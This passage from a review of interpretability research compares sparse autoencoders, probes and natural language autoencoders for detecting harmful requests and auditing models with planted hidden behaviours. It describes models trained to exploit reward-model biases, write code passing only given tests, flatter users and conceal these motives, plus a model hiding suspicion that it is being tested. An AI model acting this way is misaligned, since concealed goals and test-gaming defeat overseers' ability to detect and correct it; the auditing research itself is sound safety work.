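No published study appears to have applied these estimators to learned dictionaries. An obvious approach is to treat documents as samples and latents as features. Individual tokens would be poor samples because the method assumes independent samples, and neighbouring tokens often share a subject. The confidence intervals of Ayed and colleagues also assume that features occur independently of one another, which concepts in a text rarely do.

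The larger obstacle is that the count includes only features the detector can detect. An ecologist can notice an unfamiliar beetle in a trap, but an SAE with 16,384 latents can't activate a 16,385th. If 40 of its latents are active in exactly one of 1,000 documents, the estimate of 0.04 covers only dictionary latents that haven't been active yet. A concept without a latent will never be counted, even if it occurs in every document. With enough text, the estimate could fall to zero while the dictionary still lacks thousands of concepts. Mistaken activations have the opposite effect, because each latent that activates by mistake in a single document raises the estimate.

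Training several SAEs would widen the set of features that can be detected. Each training run then counts as a sample, and a latent with no match in any other run counts as a feature seen once. In the nine runs by Paulo and Belrose, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in the other eight, so roughly a third of the latents in a tenth SAE would be new.

These would be new latents, but not necessarily new concepts, since different latents can describe the same activations. The runs also used the same text and design, so they could all lack the same concept. Varying the text and the type of SAE between runs would make this less likely, but it would violate the estimator's assumption that the runs are repeated samples from one source.

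## Tests on models whose behaviour is known

Nobody can yet count the concepts a dictionary lacks, but researchers can test whether the gaps matter in practice. They choose a task with a known answer, such as spotting harmful requests or finding a behaviour planted in the model, and compare how well the dictionary and other tools do it.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAEs and linear probes detect that a user wants help with something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Harmful requests counted as harmful even when disguised by a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). A request that quoted harmful text but asked only for its word count was treated as harmless. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks and harmless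 framings of harmful text that the training set lacked.

The researchers trained dense probes, which give a weight to every number in the activation, and sparse probes, which use only a few SAE latents. They evaluated both by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones.

No single latent could fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 latents classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

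The researchers suspected that the SAEs had been trained on the wrong text. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on its activations on web text formatted as user prompts, not on its own replies. So the researchers used conversations to train new SAEs and, separately, to train the existing ones further. Both approaches helped about equally, but further training closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe. Resetting some latents to make room for concepts specific to chat made no clear difference. Neither did adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's training text, so exposure to examples of a concept doesn't guarantee a useful latent for it.

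Some of the missing information was in the part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct. When the researchers trained a dense probe on the original SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones. Further training the SAE on conversations reduced the drop on new prompts to 0.039.

### Why a dense probe can find what the dictionary lacks

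A linear probe computes w · x + c, where the weights w and the constant c come from labelled examples. Since x = x̂ + e, this equals

w · x̂ + w · e + c

A probe on a dictionary's reconstructions can't use information the dictionary leaves out. Suppose a toy dictionary covers only the first two of three axes, and harmful prompts have the activation (2, 1, 0.5) while harmless ones have (2, 1, 0). Both reconstructions are (2, 1, 0), so no probe on them can separate the two groups. A probe with weights w = (0, 0, 1) on the original activations separates them perfectly.

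The labels make this possible because they specify which difference the training procedure should find, even when that difference accounts for little variance. An SAE, by contrast, learns its directions from reconstruction alone.

The sparse probes may have done poorly for reasons other than a missing direction. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to represent it. The SAEs might also have learned the right concepts imperfectly. Or they might represent accidental patterns in the training prompts just as well as the real signal, so a sparse probe could fit those patterns instead. The researchers guess that several of these explanations are true.

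A much broader study reached a similar result, so harmful intent may not be an unusually bad case for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the tasks on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They expected SAEs to help most when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test text differed from the training text.

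For most of these conditions, the researchers imitated someone choosing between methods. They trained several kinds of ordinary probe, picked the one with the best AUC on validation data, and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they repeated the choice with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Including them brought no average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. For mislabelled data and for changed test text, the researchers compared a single SAE probe with ordinary logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with mislabelled data and often worse on changed text.

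In one of the tasks with changed text, a probe trained on English sentences had to detect the phrase "living room" in another language. On this task and one other, the probe did better when it used only the latent that a language model rated most relevant, instead of the eight that best separated the training examples. A third task needed all eight latents. Part of the failure therefore came from irrelevant latents, not from a lack of relevant ones.

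### The case for discovery

In a position paper, Peng and colleagues respond to results like these by arguing that SAEs are a poor choice for acting on known concepts but a good one for discovering unknown concepts. A dense probe can't find such unknown concepts because it needs labelled examples.

Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated their early sets of harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. The correction also helped the dense probes, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns and done worse on new prompts.

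An SAE may not be necessary even here. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws by running an ordinary probe over general text and reading the passages it scored highest.

The defence is also weaker for a borrowed dictionary than for one fitted to the model. An analyst can train a probe for a known concept that an SAE lacks, but will not discover an unknown one and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Borrowing is safer when the question is about a dataset rather than a model. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE for Gemma 2 could expose question marks in data intended for a larger model, because the flaw is in the text.

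### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Finding an unknown behaviour is a fairer test of discovery. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and responding to unsolvable coding problems with code that passes only the given tests.

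The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then trained each model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model only good examples of concealment, or KTO, which also shows it confessions to avoid. The fourteen behaviours and four combinations of training methods gave 56 models.

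An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every pairing of a model and a set of tools. These are some of the average success rates:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
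| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many automatically written contexts in which the model plays the user | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit for any of the four kinds of training. The five tools that use activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models trained with KTO.

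### What the SAE's failures can be blamed on

The company Goodfire had trained the borrowed SAE on layer 50 of the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using chatbot conversations, about a year before AuditBench was released. So the SAE had never been fitted to activations from the altered models, or to the documents and conversations used to plant the behaviours.

This could have left gaps in what the SAE covers, although it probably covers many of the behaviours because they involve familiar concepts. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which showed active latents for AI governance and criticism of government. With activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, it found the behaviour in 14 of 16. The activations evidently held more evidence than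 the agent got from the SAE, although the oracles read layer 40 instead of layer 50.

The tool could have lost some of that evidence before the agent saw it. It ran the model on 50 fixed prompts and kept the 50 most active latents at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed latents that concerned only syntax, and discarded any token whose remaining latents didn't share a theme. These steps make the output readable, but they favour strong latents with a common theme. A single surprising latent among ordinary ones could be what an auditor needs, and the filter might discard the whole token. The fixed prompts might also fail to activate a relevant latent. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and a latent for that behaviour might not activate unless a prompt mentioned Anthropic.

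The agent also failed to recognise relevant evidence when it had it. For the model that wrote code to pass particular tests, the SAE showed a latent about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It made the same kind of mistake without a dictionary. One summary from the other auditing agent described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, which was the planted behaviour, and Haiku mistook this for sycophancy.

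A low success rate on AuditBench is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary lacks the planted concept. To find the cause, an auditor could first check whether a probe finds the concept in the activations, then whether any latent tracks it, and finally whether that latent passes the filters.

### The same audit with different training text

An audit of another model comes closer to isolating the dictionary's effect. The audited model is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The fictional study lists 52 biases of reward models, the models that score an assistant's answers during training. One is a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Anthropic then trained this version of Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

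Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that an earlier team at Anthropic gave auditing agents SAEs trained on different text. The agents could find the target model's hidden motive with an SAE whose training text included the invented documents, but not with one whose text left them out. Both SAEs were used on the same model, so its knowledge of the biases was present in both cases.

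This is strong evidence that the SAE's training text can determine whether an audit succeeds. It also raises a doubt about the successes, because an SAE trained on the documents might mainly help an agent search for incriminating text, which is of little use to an auditor who doesn't have that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a new SAE on general text only. Agents using it found latents for separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The new SAE didn't reliably improve the agents' results, even when they could also search the target's training data.

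### Replacing the dictionary with text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which does away with the fixed list of directions. One language model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation and ĥ the rebuilt version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖²

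Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the second keeps only the layers up to the one being explained. The first can't yet read an activation, so the researchers begin by training it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. The second model then learns to rebuild activations from the first model's descriptions, while reinforcement learning rewards the first for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

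NLAs trained only on the summaries explained about 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80% (an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4). Many public SAEs have similar figures, but the comparison is rough because the NLA method first scales every activation to length 1.

A good score could be misleading if the two models had developed a private code. The second model might then rebuild the activation from odd word choices that mean nothing to a human reader. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or reordered their points. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

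In the audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive without access to the target's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then applied the NLA to the response and found explanations that described the habit as a known bias of reward models. Some explanations named the Oxford study, although the study did not appear in the NLA's training text. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of separate habits that agents found.

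The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the invented documents, whereas an SAE starts without that knowledge. The NLA's success shows that an auditor without the training data can recover this knowledge, but not how much of the NLA's advantage over SAEs comes from using words instead of directions.

The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model, while NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Earlier work with SAEs had also failed to find latents for the general idea at later layers. An auditor who tried only a late layer could therefore have missed the motive with either tool.

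### Descriptions that are wrong

A dictionary can describe an unfamiliar concept with an unrelated label, as Dorrell's SAE did with beaches and indented code. An NLA can be wrong in far more ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of its claims about the input text were false, and that this share stayed roughly constant throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the text didn't mention.

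Most false claims were related to the text. Claims about a general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore read descriptions for themes and check details in other ways.

The reconstruction error is only a weak check on a description's accuracy. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers could also measure accuracy only for claims about the input, which can be compared with the text. Auditors most want claims about what the model believes, and there is no similar record to check those against.

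The researchers tested whether the descriptions changed when they should. They searched the descriptions for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of these 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how strongly the model suspects a test.

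### What ordinary language may miss

An NLA can combine words freely, so it doesn't have the SAE's problem of concepts that have no latent. But its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, and its training rewards explained variance, as SAE training does, so a description may leave out a concept that accounts for very little variance.

The starting summaries could create another bias. Claude was asked to give the four or five features most important for predicting what comes next, and the descriptions kept the same style throughout training. Features that help predict text may be easier for an NLA to describe than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they didn't study this carefully.

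Some concepts may have no convenient description, a problem Hewitt and colleagues hope to solve with new words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model holds information it can't express, though they don't know how common such information is. For example, a model trained to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears might be unable to name the phrase, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. A description of one activation also can't show how concepts are arranged in activation space, such as the circle formed by the days of the week.

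An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. When they sampled 50 tokens from each response instead, they missed some cases in which Claude openly wrote that it was being tested, because few of the sampled tokens came from that passage. SAEs and probes need less compute, so they can run on far more text.

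### Predicting what would change an answer

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because fine-tuning can leave a concept active even when the prompt is unrelated to it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on natural behaviours. An AI investigator looked for unexpected responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edited the prompts to find the cause.

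In one case, Gemma 3 27B read code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and usually described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

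Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into questions for a second AI agent. The agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would substantially change the behaviour. An edit counted as a true cause if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false cause if the change was at most 15 points. The agent predicted either from the conversation alone or with help from an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle.

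None of the tools helped. For Gemma, with 1,294 questions, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and on how much the agent could use it. None of these changes was clearly different from zero. The overall result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the model under study, and with models from three companies making the predictions.

Missing concepts don't seem to be the main reason the tools failed to explain the behaviour. The Gemma SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2 and were trained on conversations, so they suited the task better than most borrowed dictionaries. The tools' output almost always described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it almost never connected them. The NLA stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

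Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools help people think of new explanations. They took four case studies from the work on NLAs, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for possible causes. In one case, Claude had answered an English prompt in Russian. Using the NLA, researchers found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. One of the older models included this cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six. Six out of ten was the lowest result for either model across the four cases.

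This weakens the case for discovery when an auditor already has a strange behaviour to explain, but less so when nobody has noticed the behaviour yet. The counterfactual test also covers only causes that editing the prompt can reveal, and anyone able to make the edit could find those causes without an interpretability tool. Auditors need the tools most for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

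### Where this work stands in December 2026

Results like these have changed what the largest interpretability teams work on. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority after their comparison with probes, but still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving practical safety problems directly.

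Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, described in Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Translating activations into text has proved more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
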